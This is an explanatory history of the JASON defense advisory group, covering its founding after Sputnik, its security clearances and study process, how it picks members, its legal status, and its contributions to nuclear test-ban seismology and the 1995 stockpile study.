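# JASON and the Independent Scientists Cleared to Advise on Defense

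## What is JASON, and why was it founded?

JASON is a group of between 30 and 60 scientists who advise the United States government on technical questions. They answer questions for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy (which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads) and the intelligence agencies, and about half of their work is secret. Most members keep their university posts, and the group does most of its advisory work together over several weeks each summer. Theoretical physicists have always been the largest contingent, but the group now also includes biologists, chemists, oceanographers, mathematicians and computer scientists. The members, who call themselves Jasons, have included eleven Nobel laureates. Unlike most government advisers, they choose their own new members and hold security clearances. A non-profit company, currently MITRE, manages the contract.

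### Clearances and secret work

A security clearance is official permission to see secret information up to a stated level, usually confidential, secret or top secret. Before granting one, the government looks into the applicant's past, associates and loyalties. The holder must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information has judged that the holder's work requires it. A physicist with a top secret clearance for radar work has no right to read about warhead design. This rule limits the damage any one spy can do, but it also means fewer people are able to notice a mistake.

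In open science, anyone competent can challenge a published claim, including rivals. Far fewer people can review a secret weapons program, and most of them work on it or fund it. Charles Townes, the Columbia University physicist who did much to set up JASON, gave an example to the historian Finn Aaserud (1987), in *Charles Townes*. In the summer of 1957, Townes joined a study of what the Air Force would need over the next 25 years. The panel wanted to recommend work on satellites, but the Air Force asked them to remove the recommendation because Congress might consider satellites a waste of money and cut its budget. The panel reluctantly agreed. The Soviets launched the first satellite that October, and the Air Force never issued the report. Townes later met similar pressure at the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, where, he said, officials wanted particular results and the outside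 analysts struggled to keep the findings objective. He was recalling these events thirty years later, and the analysts were his own staff, though the satellite story does not flatter him.

### Sputnik and a laboratory without a director

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in missiles and space, and in 1958 the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, today DARPA) to catch up. ARPA had money but few technical staff, so it drew on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit founded in 1956 under the auspices of several universities, which supplied civilian scientists to the Pentagon. Herbert York, ARPA's first technical head, was an IDA employee. According to Townes, IDA's staff effectively made many of the Pentagon's research decisions in those years,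 and a civil servant then signed the papers.

The Princeton physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and their economist colleague Oskar Morgenstern wanted something more lasting. Wheeler had worried for some time about the supply of scientists for defense. In an interview with Aaserud (*John Wheeler*, 1988), he connected his interest in a national defense laboratory with what he had seen in postwar Holland and France. On March 24, 1958, the three wrote to James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, asking for a better way to bring first-rate scientists into national security work and leave them free once they were there.

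That letter seems to have been the proposal for Project 137, a study in the summer of 1958 that brought together 23 scientists to consider what the country could do in response to Sputnik. The format was familiar, since civilian scientists had done some of their most influential defense work in the summer studies of the 1950s, according to Physics Today (2006). Project 137 mixed senior scientists such as Wigner with physicists in their thirties, among them Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner. Its best-remembered product was Bassoon, a scheme by the physicist Nick Christofilos for signaling to submerged submarines with extremely long radio waves. The Navy's eventual version carried so little information that it was useful mainly for telling a submarine to come up for a full message.

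Wheeler meant the summer to lead to a permanent institution, which he and his colleagues called an initiation laboratory, where scientists would do basic research for defense and start new projects. York asked Wheeler to direct it, but Wheeler, who had already worked full-time on the effort for half a year, declined, as did Goldberger. The plan went no further. *Sputnik and the "Princeton three": the national security laboratory that was not to be* (Aaserud, 1995) gives its history.

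The lack of a director was probably a symptom of a wider problem. David Katcher, the IDA editor who became JASON's first executive secretary, told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of David Katcher*, that hardly any of the scientists the planners wanted could have left their research for two years. He also thought a full-time laboratory might have dried them up as scientists. They were useful to the Pentagon because they were active in research, which the laboratory would have required them to give up.

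### The company that four physicists nearly formed

Four of the younger physicists, Goldberger, Watson, Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann, decided to sell their services directly to the Pentagon through their own firm, Theoretical Physics Incorporated, with Goldberger as president. They knew one another from summers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Kenneth M. Watson, 1986 February 10* (1986), Watson, Goldberger and Gell-Mann also consulted for Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. Many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries through such work, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), but a defense contractor acted as middleman and made twice as much from the arrangement as they did. Palladium places the four men's plan at Berkeley,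 where Watson had moved in 1957, but Goldberger was at Princeton and Gell-Mann at the California Institute of Technology.

Marvin Stern, a mathematician at General Dynamics, Convair's parent company, turned them toward IDA. Stern had taken part in Project 137 and several other panels, and he kept meeting the same people on all of them. He told Aaserud (1987), in *Interview of Marvin Stern*, that he wanted to find bright young academics who had never seen a defense problem, show them a range of problems without any instructions, and see what they took up. He admitted that he also wanted to get them hooked. At a follow-up meeting on Bassoon, held on an estate near Boston, he mentioned his plan to Albert Hill, then IDA's director of research. Hill took him over to James McCormack, a vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former head of IDA, who liked the idea.

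Stern then wrote to Garrison Norton, IDA's president, proposing that IDA contract with individual scientists who would stay at their universities. He named eight physicists he had already approached, including all four partners in the planned firm. The transcript of Stern's interview dates this letter July 7, 1957, but the transcript of Townes's interview gives July 7, 1959. The later year must be right, since Stern discussed Project 137 in the letter and quoted what the Princeton professors wrote to Killian in 1958.

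Two weeks after Stern wrote, Townes accepted a two-year job as vice president and director of research at IDA. Stern brought him the idea soon after he arrived, around the start of September. Townes argued that the physicists' private company could make money, but the government would treat it like any other contractor. At Los Alamos, they had been insiders with access to all the information, and he thought they needed a home like IDA to keep that access. He and Stern flew to Los Alamos to make the case, and after some persuasion the physicists gave up the company.

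Stern and Townes remembered the trip differently. Stern recalled going to meet Goldberger there, while Townes recalled that Goldberger was away. Townes also remembered Stern telling him about the planned company and saying he had been arguing against it. Stern told Aaserud that he had known nothing about any company, and he had also forgotten his letter to Norton until he saw it. The two men gave these interviews within three weeks of each other in May 1987. Where their accounts differ from the 1958 and 1959 letters that Aaserud showed them, the letters deserve more trust.

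The letters also indicate that the agreement in principle probably came in the early fall of 1959, before the December meeting at Los Alamos where the founders are often said to have launched JASON. Hill was urging Norton to follow up on "the Los Alamos group" by August 13. On October 13, Watson wrote to Townes suggesting a first topic, a fusion device named Astron, in terms that already treated the physicists as part of IDA. An attendance list for a meeting of Project JASON is dated December 17. The formal start is usually put in January 1960, and according to Physics Today, the Defense Department's funding began that year.

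Who counts as a founder of JASON depends on where one starts the story. SNAC's *Oral history interview with Keith Allan Brueckner, 1986 July 2* (1986), a catalog summary of Brueckner's recollections, describes Project 137 as later becoming JASON, which would put Wheeler first. Townes and Stern both denied that JASON grew out of Project 137. Townes credited the idea to Stern, and Stern pointed out that Project 137 had asked established figures for spectacular inventions, whereas he wanted newcomers and asked them for nothing in particular. A third candidate is the circle around Goldberger, who had organized themselves before IDA approached them. SNAC's *Oral history interview with Sam B. Treiman, 1986 December 18* (1986) also calls Treiman, one of the eight physicists in Stern's letter, a founding member. Aaserud suggested to Katcher that two developments had met, the Princeton plan for a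 laboratory and the younger men's plan for a firm. This fits the letters best, since Goldberger, Watson and Brueckner were involved in both plans and Stern presented his scheme to Norton as a replacement for the laboratory.

### Terms with the Pentagon

York had moved up by then to direct research and engineering for the whole Defense Department. The first money came from his part of the Pentagon through ARPA, which wanted control in return. Townes recalled that George Sutton, York's successor as ARPA's technical head, and Roy Johnson, its director, both tried to have the group report to them. Townes and Norton accepted the money but refused to let ARPA supervise the group. The physicists would belong to IDA and take questions from any part of the administration, including the CIA and the White House. Other agencies liked this arrangement, partly because they were not paying for it.

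Sutton also wanted to call the group Project Sunrise. The physicists thought that name was sappy, and Mildred Goldberger, the chairman's wife, proposed Jason, after the hero of Greek myth who led the Argonauts. Aaserud believed she found the name in an IDA yearbook, whose editor picked a mythological or historical figure each year to represent the institute's work and had recently chosen Jason. The name is not an acronym, although people have read it as the initials of the months July through November.

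Townes had more trouble with clearances. The ordinary rule required each Jason to show a need to know for each subject, which would not have worked for a group that was supposed to find its own problems. Townes asked for a general need to know covering the whole field and got it, which was very unusual. His main argument in Washington was that the scientists who had advised the government since the Second World War were getting old, and the country would need successors who already knew its secrets.

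Some of the young physicists had expressed political views that alarmed the investigators. Townes said that every candidate was eventually cleared. Katcher knew of no refusals either, but he suspected that people made quiet inquiries beforehand and lost interest in a candidate if trouble seemed likely. If he was right, the lack of refusals is weak evidence that the investigators were tolerant.

Goldberger became chairman, and Wheeler, Wigner, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller became senior advisers. Their role was to give the young group some authority and to reassure its members, who were nervous about what they were getting into. The four advisers did little of the technical work.

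Goldberger had refused to direct a laboratory but agreed to lead JASON, mostly because it took less time. Members met for a summer study and a couple of weekends a year. JASON was also cheaper than a laboratory and easier to change. IDA handled the administration, so Katcher arranged pay, travel and briefings, and dealt with resentment among IDA's full-time analysts, who tended to regard the visitors as dabblers. Only Townes had to leave his research for any length of time, and he did so while his group was trying to build the first laser.

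### Why they joined

Townes gave duty as his reason. He admired the physicists of the wartime generation for continuing to advise the government, and he did not see how he could believe that scientists owed something to society and then say he was too busy. Katcher thought that many Jasons wanted above all to keep the peace. He said somebody had to work out what the new weapons would do, or officials might be tempted to try them to find out. Some members did not want to think about weapons at all. Robert Gomer, a physical chemist from Chicago, told Townes early on that he doubted he belonged in the group. Townes encouraged him to work on arms control, which he did for some time.

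Money mattered as well, and Townes, Stern and Katcher probably understated it in their interviews. They were looking back after a quarter of a century on work they were proud of, and none of them had been a partner in Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Still, the partners gave up a firm they had almost finished setting up so that they could see secret information and work with their friends. Katcher considered the friendships quite important. The participants in Project 137 had enjoyed one another's company and wanted more of it, and physicists with the same training could have conversations in shorthand that outsiders found hard to join.

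Palladium describes York and his Pentagon office as intensely interested in getting the smartest young physicists to work on military problems, now that the veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, were growing older. Townes and Stern also wanted young physicists, and at first they got them. Some years later, Stern visited a JASON summer session and noticed that the people there were the same ones he had started with.

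## How is a JASON study done?

A JASON study starts when a government agency, known as the sponsor, asks a question. A few Jasons hear secret briefings, work on the problem together for part of a summer, and give the agency a report. JASON holds closed meetings and does not publicize its membership, according to *The Secret History of the JASONs*, a 2006 notice from the Federation of American Scientists. Outsiders therefore know how the group works mainly from interviews and contract papers. The interviews are most detailed for the 1960s, when the process was much less formal.

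### Finding a question

Katcher, who ran JASON's office for its first seven years, told Aaserud that topics came from every possible source. The military suggested some. Several Jasons had ties to the President's Science Advisory Committee and knew which technical uncertainties were holding up decisions at the White House. Katcher picked up others from his colleagues at IDA. Nobody assigned the members problems. Each Jason considered whether a problem interested him and whether he could do something useful about it. Katcher thought interest came first, because nobody could tell in advance what would be useful. He also thought most Pentagon officials did not know what theoretical physicists could do for them.

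By about 1970, the choice of topics had become a yearly argument. Alexander Flax, who became IDA's president in 1969, told Aaserud (1991), in *Interview of Alexander Flax*, that nobody had ever put JASON's independence in writing, and that it depended on an understanding between people who kept changing. The Jasons wanted to study anything within the Defense Department. ARPA, which held the contract, considered some subjects too sensitive or already well covered, and wanted to decide where more work was needed. Flax, caught between the two, argued that ARPA had little to lose by letting the Jasons try. Twenty years later he could not remember any of the disputed topics, so his account doesn't show which side was being unreasonable.

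Congress had even less say. In 1971 Senator Edmund Muskie wrote to ask whether Congress could have help from JASON. Flax answered that ARPA would have to authorize the work, although Muskie was free to organize the same scientists as individuals. Flax suspected that the senator had hoped to use the Pentagon's money too, and the matter went no further.

Today an agency commissions each study through a task order, in effect a small contract, under an umbrella contract held by MITRE. An unnamed official told Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, that this arrangement lets any government agency commission a study. The contractor also prepares the proposals, according to a May 2026 Pentagon notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

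The members still negotiate over the question. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become JASON's head, told the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, that they work with the sponsor "to find the right study". Five to ten sponsors brought questions each summer, and JASON had more requests than it could accept, so it could choose among them. It has less freedom to start its own studies. Joyce said the budget was the sum of the studies under way, which suggests that members spend little of the summer on questions no agency will pay for.

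### What JASON will and won't study

According to Finkbeiner, a question for JASON has to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and the answer has to be technical, meaning it rests on equations and arguments from scientific first principles. In the 1960s, for example, JASON considered whether the right satellite could detect the infrared signature of an enemy missile launch. Physicists can calculate how much heat a rocket gives off and how much of it a detector in orbit would pick up. Whether the country should build a missile defense also depends on its cost and how other countries would react, so physicists can't work that out the same way.

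JASON does not advise on policy, and it turns down social science. Agencies have occasionally asked for help in understanding insurgents and terrorists, but the Jasons did not think they could do such studies well. They did look at a statistical problem, the unpredictability of rare events such as terrorist attacks when good data are scarce. According to Aaserud, there was talk in the late 1960s of bringing in social scientists, but nothing came of it at the time.

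Keeping to technical questions probably helped people with very different politics work together. Katcher said political views may have affected which subjects members chose but never intruded on the work. The drawback is that a sponsor can ask whether a weapon would work without asking whether anyone should want it. A Jason who objects to the weapon can decline to work on the study, but the rules leave little room for stating that objection in the report.

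### Briefings and the summer's work

Once JASON has agreed to study a question, the sponsor has to share its secret information. In the 1960s, members were briefed at weekend meetings, and defense officials often came in the summer to present a problem themselves. The Jasons were not always patient listeners. When a group led by the oceanographer Walter Munk went to evaluate a program at a Navy laboratory, the hosts began with an organization chart. Munk told them to skip it, which left two hours empty in a tight schedule, and Katcher never forgot how panicked they looked. JASON rarely reviewed other people's programs then, but did so more often as agencies got to know the group.

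As far as Katcher knew, the early Jasons generally had the same clearance, and everyone heard what everyone else was doing. Sharing work that openly must be harder now. The contractor has to run a secure facility and manage clearances that extend to "sensitive compartmented information" and "special access programs", according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a summary of the Pentagon's notice. Both terms refer to secrets that even people with top secret clearances can see only if someone has approved them for that subject. Members with different permissions cannot argue about everything together, so studies probably get less criticism from other Jasons.

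JASON members do most of the work over six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, in what they call grubby little offices. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group* places these offices at General Atomics, a defense contractor. The contractor that manages JASON must also host at least four meetings a year.

In Katcher's time, members volunteered for problems. Some worked alone, and larger groups divided a problem into parts and compared results later, but he thought pairs worked best. Anyone who heard about a study and was interested could join. JASON occasionally does experiments, though it declines to give examples. The members told Finkbeiner that much of the group's value came from long, argumentative sessions, so they dislike it when colleagues come for only part of the summer.

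### The report and its release

The early Jasons wrote technical papers, but none of them wanted to write briefs for officials, so Katcher, JASON's office manager, wrote summaries for the military sponsors. He understood a study's purpose and results but not the physics. He asked members to check his drafts, but they sent back so few corrections that he doubted they had read the drafts carefully. Some sponsors may therefore have known JASON's early work mainly through his summaries.

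The contractor now coordinates a final report for each sponsor. Jasons also present important results in person, sometimes to the most senior officials. Flax recalled that they briefed Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, on their plan to slow the movement of troops and supplies into South Vietnam.

The sponsor largely controls what happens to the report after that. Between half and three-quarters of the studies were classified in 2011, but sponsors can withhold unclassified reports too. The Department of Agriculture paid for a 2016 study called *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production* and later refused a Freedom of Information Act request for it. Its lawyers cited the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice that officials receive before they make a decision. The refusal was under appeal when Aftergood reported it in April 2019. Agencies could make the same argument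 about many other JASON reports, since they usually want the group's advice before making a decision.

JASON publishes some of its work. Katcher said the theory behind a study was mostly unclassified, even when the results were secret. One published study covered how trace gases add to the warming caused by carbon dioxide, but he thought it was written up so briefly that other scientists in the field took a while to see its importance. JASON does not formally track what sponsors do with its advice.

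### Who gets in, and how long they stay

JASON's steering committee chooses new members, according to *The Jasons*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky's (2006) review of Finkbeiner's book about the group. In the 1960s the committee had four or five people. Members proposed scientists they knew, and Katcher remembered no set rules or formal vote, though he imagined that a serious objection would have kept someone out. A candidate might come for a trial summer, but getting a clearance was such a nuisance that both sides usually wanted to be fairly sure beforehand. Scientists who felt overlooked sometimes complained to Katcher, who took this as a sign that they didn't know anyone more useful to complain to.

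Members can stay as long as they like unless the group's leaders ask them to leave. Panofsky had been a Jason for 41 years when he wrote his review. In 2011, Joyce had been one for 14 years, which was still below the median. He said it took that long to learn who the players were and how things were done. Long memberships also help sponsors, because older Jasons remember what previous officials tried.

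JASON paid its members $850 a day in 2004. A Jason who worked five days a week for all six weeks would have earned $25,500 that summer, and Finkbeiner wrote that members could make ten times as much consulting for industry. Like the founders, they came out of duty and for the good company, and they compared working together on subjects new to all of them to being back in graduate school. Giving up the time was harder for them than giving up the money. The first Jasons were mostly theorists with free summers, but many of their successors had laboratories to run. Some came for only four days a week or skipped a year, and in 2011 JASON's biggest challenge was getting members to attend regularly.

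JASON started with about 20 members and had close to 40 later in the 1960s, by Aaserud's estimate. The Nautilus Institute gave the number as 50 in 2002. Finkbeiner interviewed 36 Jasons for her 2006 book and described them as roughly half the membership, which implies a total of about 70, but in 2011 she gave the number as 30 to 40. The Pentagon put it at about 70 in May 2026. The higher figures probably include senior advisers and others who rarely attend, so the group has not necessarily doubled since 2011.

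JASON's members were at first nearly all physicists, but this changed gradually. In the early 1970s DARPA moved into materials and computer science, and JASON began adding people from other fields after some acrimony. By the end of the 1980s it had computer scientists, mathematicians, engineers and oceanographers. Biologists arrived in the 1990s, and JASON ran training sessions to help them and the physicists understand each other. In these sessions, physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half of the members were physicists.

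Sponsors had some influence on these changes, though they did not pick anyone. Joyce planned to summarize each member's expertise in keywords and ask regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. A sponsor could then ask for more biology, but JASON would decide which biologists to invite.

### A closed circle?

People have complained about self-selection almost from the beginning. Katcher had to fend off officials who wanted limited terms and regular rotation. Under Flax, the Defense Department complained that the group was inbred and had too many physicists. Flax thought both complaints had some merit, but pointed out that the Vietnam War had made it nearly impossible to recruit on campuses. Like Katcher, he saw an advantage in the physicists' shared training. In 2011, only 10 percent of the Jasons were women. Senior physicists were mostly men, but that cannot fully explain the figure,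 because half the members by then came from other fields. Self-selection probably contributed, since people who invite colleagues they know tend to invite people like themselves.

JASON's defenders reply that letting agencies choose its members would be worse. FAS's *JASON Abides* argues that insisting on choosing its own members protects the group's studies from being skewed. An agency that wanted a particular answer could otherwise appoint people likely to give it. JASON gave up its contract with DARPA rather than accept three members the agency had picked.

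This is a good argument against letting sponsors choose, but it does not address the complaint about who gets invited. JASON could advertise for candidates, or limit how long people serve, and still make every choice itself. Katcher objected that fixed terms would treat unusual people as interchangeable, and said that nobody had reason to complain as long as the group was useful. Joyce's point about experience is stronger, since a Jason who left after five years would take a lot of knowledge with him. Neither man explained why so few of the people who stayed for decades were women.

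### How JASON differs from official boards

The Defense Department chooses its other scientific advisers, and many of them come from the defense industry. For decades the most senior group of these advisers was the Defense Science Board, which the Pentagon merged into a new board in 2026. The Army, Navy and Air Force have also had their own boards. Flax was the Air Force's chief scientist from 1959 to 1961, which gave him a seat on the committees that chose the members and study topics of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board.

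Sponsors told Finkbeiner why an agency with its own advisory board might also want JASON, but they would offer only hypothetical examples. In one, a director wants to develop a technology that turns out not to work. His board is reluctant to end the project and recommends further research. He suspects the board is being polite, so he asks JASON. A hypothetical like this is better evidence of JASON's reputation than of how official boards behave.

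The National Academies, private bodies that also elect their own members, are more independent of the Pentagon but slower, and can take years to report. Before a study begins, their staff and the sponsor agree on a written statement of task, according to the National Research Council, which ran these studies for the Academies. The statement determines what expertise and balance of views the study committee needs. The Academies prefer unclassified work and do no research of their own for these studies.

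| | JASON | Defense Science Board (until 2026) | Service science boards | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks members | JASON's steering committee | The Defense Department | The service, with the board's leaders | The Academies |
| Who picks questions | Sponsor and JASON together | Mainly the Defense Department | The service, with the board's leaders | Sponsor and Academies together |
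| Access to secrets | Yes, often highly restricted | Yes | Yes | Possible, but they prefer open work |
| Speed | Usually one summer | Usually months to over a year | Usually months to a year | Often years |
| Publication | Sponsor largely decides | Some unclassified reports | Some unclassified reports | Most reports |

A department can abolish a board it created, as the Navy did with its Naval Research Advisory Committee shortly before April 2019. It can stop paying JASON, but it cannot merge the group with another or appoint a new set of members.

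### Does the Federal Advisory Committee Act apply?

Official boards have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires a charter, detailed minutes and a fairly balanced membership. A federal official has to attend their meetings and can adjourn them. The public generally has a right to attend the meetings and see the boards' documents, with exceptions for secret material. Study committees at the National Academies follow a separate part of the Act, Section 15, according to the National Academies' *Space Studies Board Annual Report 2019* (2021).

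The Act very probably does not apply to JASON, though this is an inference from rules and rulings about other groups. The most useful ruling is *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), which Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote as a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of biomedical societies to advise it on food safety, and the federation assembled seven experts. A trade publication and two public interest groups sued, arguing that the experts were an advisory committee and had to meet in public.

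The Act covers committees that an agency has "established or utilized". Ginsburg, following a Supreme Court decision of the previous year, read both words narrowly: an agency establishes a committee by forming it, and utilizes an outside group only if the group is so closely tied to the agency that officials can manage it. The federation had proposed the panel, chosen its members, set its agenda and scheduled its meetings, so the Act did not apply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What types of committees or groups are not covered* similarly exempts groups that contractors create, unless the executive branch actually manages or controls them.

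JASON seems to fit. A 2013 Army contract notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Notice of Intent* (2013), described it as a group of private individuals in a program operated by MITRE. No agency chooses the members or runs the meetings. The same regulation exempts the CIA's advisory committees, so JASON's work for that agency would probably fall outside the Act anyway.

Unlike the Jasons, who write their own reports, the food safety experts reported to the federation, which was going to review their work and write the final report itself. Ginsburg also noted that the experts were not managed by a semiprivate body that the government had helped create. The Pentagon intends to restrict the JASON contract to research centers that are federally funded or affiliated with universities. Such centers are closer to the government than a federation of scientific societies is. A lawyer who wanted to bring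 JASON under the Act would probably begin with these differences, but would still have to show that federal officials manage the group. That would be much easier if the officials had picked its members.

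## What did JASON contribute to nuclear test bans?

Outsiders can rarely tell what JASON's advice achieved, but Finkbeiner considered its work on nuclear test bans an exception. In the early 1960s, Jasons studied whether a country could detect another's underground nuclear tests. In 1995, they studied whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and about a week after they finished, President Clinton announced that he would seek a complete ban. The evidence that JASON affected policy is much stronger for 1995 than for the early years.

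### Earthquake or explosion?

A nuclear test in the open air releases radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. A test deep underground may release none, so other countries have to rely on seismic waves to detect it. Earthquakes make seismic waves too, so a country that wanted to cheat could hope its tests would pass for earthquakes.

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which mostly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and more of the energy goes into shear waves and slow waves along the surface. Seismologists compare these waves to tell a test from an earthquake. They also estimate the depth, because many earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can put a bomb. Both methods are harder to use on small events, whose surface waves disappear into the background noise.

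Seismologists measure a signal's strength by its magnitude, on a scale where each step of one means ten times as much ground motion. Test-ban talks began in 1958, and the negotiators needed to know what magnitude a bomb of a given yield (the energy of the explosion, in kilotons of TNT) would produce. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, they wanted this to estimate how many earthquakes each year would be at least as large as a test of that yield. The first formula relating magnitude to yield was based on a series of chemical explosions and one underground nuclear test.

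With so little data, the two sides disagreed even about single explosions. In 1960 the Soviet delegation reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test would have in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets had given no details to support it. In *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) compared records from hundreds of explosions and found the Soviet claim understandable. By then, seismologists knew that a test in Nevada registers about half a magnitude lower than the same test at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

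### Muffling a 5-kiloton test

For the Kazakh site, Khalturin and colleagues gave a formula that Ringdal and others had published in 1992:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(*Y*)

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so a 5-kiloton test in hard rock has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 5.0. The Nevada formula gives about 4.5 for the same test. An American who used the Nevada formula to judge Soviet tests would have mistaken a 5-kiloton test for one of about 20 kilotons.

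A country can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits against the rock, so the explosion crushes the rock and sends out a strong shock wave. In a big enough chamber, the pressure has fallen by the time it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking.

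Full decoupling is usually said to reduce ground motion seventyfold. The logarithm of 70 is about 1.85, so the magnitude of the 5-kiloton test would fall from 5.0 to about 3.1. Another calculation divides the yield by 70, as if the bomb had released only about 70 tons, and gives 3.6. Khalturin and colleagues put a fully decoupled test of about 5 kilotons between 3 and 3.5, which fits the ground-motion calculation better.

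Muffled tests were a serious problem in 1960. In 1958, experts from both sides had met in Geneva and outlined a network of about 180 listening posts that they hoped could identify most tests down to 5 kilotons. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that would register above magnitude 4.75. A muffled 5-kiloton test would have been far below that threshold. It would also have been harder to distinguish from earthquakes, which become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude.

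Today's network is much better. Floyd (2026) reports in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that it has more than 300 stations and laboratories in over 90 countries and can detect a 500-ton explosion. Robert Floyd heads the organization that runs the network, so he has reason to praise it, but he also notes that it detected every test North Korea has declared. By the formula above, a 500-ton explosion in hard rock would register at about magnitude 4.2. A fully muffled 5-kiloton test would register about one magnitude lower, so the network might miss it.

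Stations closer to a test site can detect much weaker signals. In a joint Soviet-American experiment in Kazakhstan in 1987, chemical explosions of only 9 tons registered at about magnitude 3.1, the same as the muffled test in the example. Identifying what caused such a signal is harder than detecting it. Murphy, Marshall and colleagues (1995) warned in *Calibration of Local Magnitude Scales for use in Seismic Monitoring* that where decoupling was plausible, monitors would routinely have to identify many events between magnitudes 2.0 and 3.5.

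Mines and quarries add less to this problem than expected. The formula implied that industrial blasting would cause several events an hour between magnitudes 3 and 3.5, but Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable blasts than such estimates predicted. Mining companies usually fire many small charges one after another, which sends out much weaker waves than a single large charge. A state hiding a test would also have to dig the chamber unnoticed and keep radioactive gas from leaking out.

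### What did the early Jasons add?

Latter and his colleagues, not JASON, invented the theory of decoupling. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose main client was the Air Force. Finkbeiner reported that the early Jasons studied whether an underground cave would muffle a test, and how to distinguish tests from earthquakes. Negotiators were already arguing about earthquakes in 1958, before JASON existed. Finkbeiner did not describe what the Jasons found, so it is hard to say whether they solved part of the problem or mainly checked other people's work.

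Palladium credits JASON with much more. It reports that JASON's analysis of nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, in water and underground, and of ways to detect them, "was credited with being critical" to the American decision to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but does not say by whom. In its account, the analysis made the government confident that it could check whether the Soviets were complying.

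The treaty itself is a reason to doubt this. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal because they were the hardest to verify and Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to inspect suspicious events on Soviet territory. Whatever JASON learned about seismology did not give either government enough confidence to ban them. The United States did not need JASON to detect tests in the open air, since it had detected the first Soviet bomb from its debris in 1949.

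JASON could have helped most with explosions in space and at very high altitudes, which were less familiar. Its member Christofilos, the physicist behind the Bassoon submarine scheme, knew the subject unusually well because he had proposed Operation Argus, a series of high-altitude nuclear explosions that the United States carried out in 1958. A useful contribution is therefore plausible, but "critical" is too strong without a named report or an official who remembered using it.

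The treaty also had political reasons that had little to do with detection. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) attributes the treaty to protests against the health and environmental effects of testing. IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, is inclined to credit protesters, but its explanation fits what the treaty banned, since open-air tests spread the most fallout. The nuclear powers continued testing underground.

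### The 1995 study

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosion in 1992. By 1995, it was negotiating a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that would also cover underground tests, and officials disagreed over whether to allow very small ones. In 1994, the Energy Department had asked JASON to review stockpile stewardship, the department's plan to maintain old warheads with inspections, laboratory experiments and computer models. The public summary of JASON's 1995 study doesn't name a sponsor, but the sponsor was almost certainly the Energy Department again, since it was responsible for the warheads.

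*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed every type of warhead the country planned to keep. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, chaired the group of 14 authors. Four of them had spent much of their careers at the weapons laboratories: John Kammerdiener and John Richter at Los Alamos, Seymour Sack at Livermore and Robert Peurifoy at Sandia. Another author, Richard Garwin, had worked on the design of the first hydrogen bomb. Their experience made the study hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders, but it also raised the question of how independent the study was.

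The activist Greg Mello had already raised that question about the 1994 study, which Drell also chaired. In Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship*, Mello argued that JASON was not independent because many members, including Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department. He also complained that nobody had asked JASON which stewardship projects were essential or worth their cost. The second complaint is harder to answer, because a panel can give honest answers and still help its sponsor if the sponsor leaves out the awkward questions.

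What designers can learn from a small test depends on how a warhead works. In a modern American warhead, high explosive crushes a hollow shell of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The heat ignites a small amount of hydrogen gas inside the shell, and neutrons from the burning gas make the plutonium release far more energy. Designers call this step boosting and the whole first stage the primary. The primary then sets off the secondary, which releases most of the warhead's energy.

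| Yield of the test | What the test could show | What JASON concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether the warhead stays safe if its explosive goes off by accident at one point | The United States had no need of such tests |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the chain reaction before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to about 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Useful for the arsenal only if the tests continued indefinitely |
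| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | Possibly necessary if a very serious fault appeared |

The smallest tests, known as hydronuclear tests, require drastic changes to the primary, so they provide little information about small changes in a real warhead. JASON did support experiments in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and thought a treaty should allow them.

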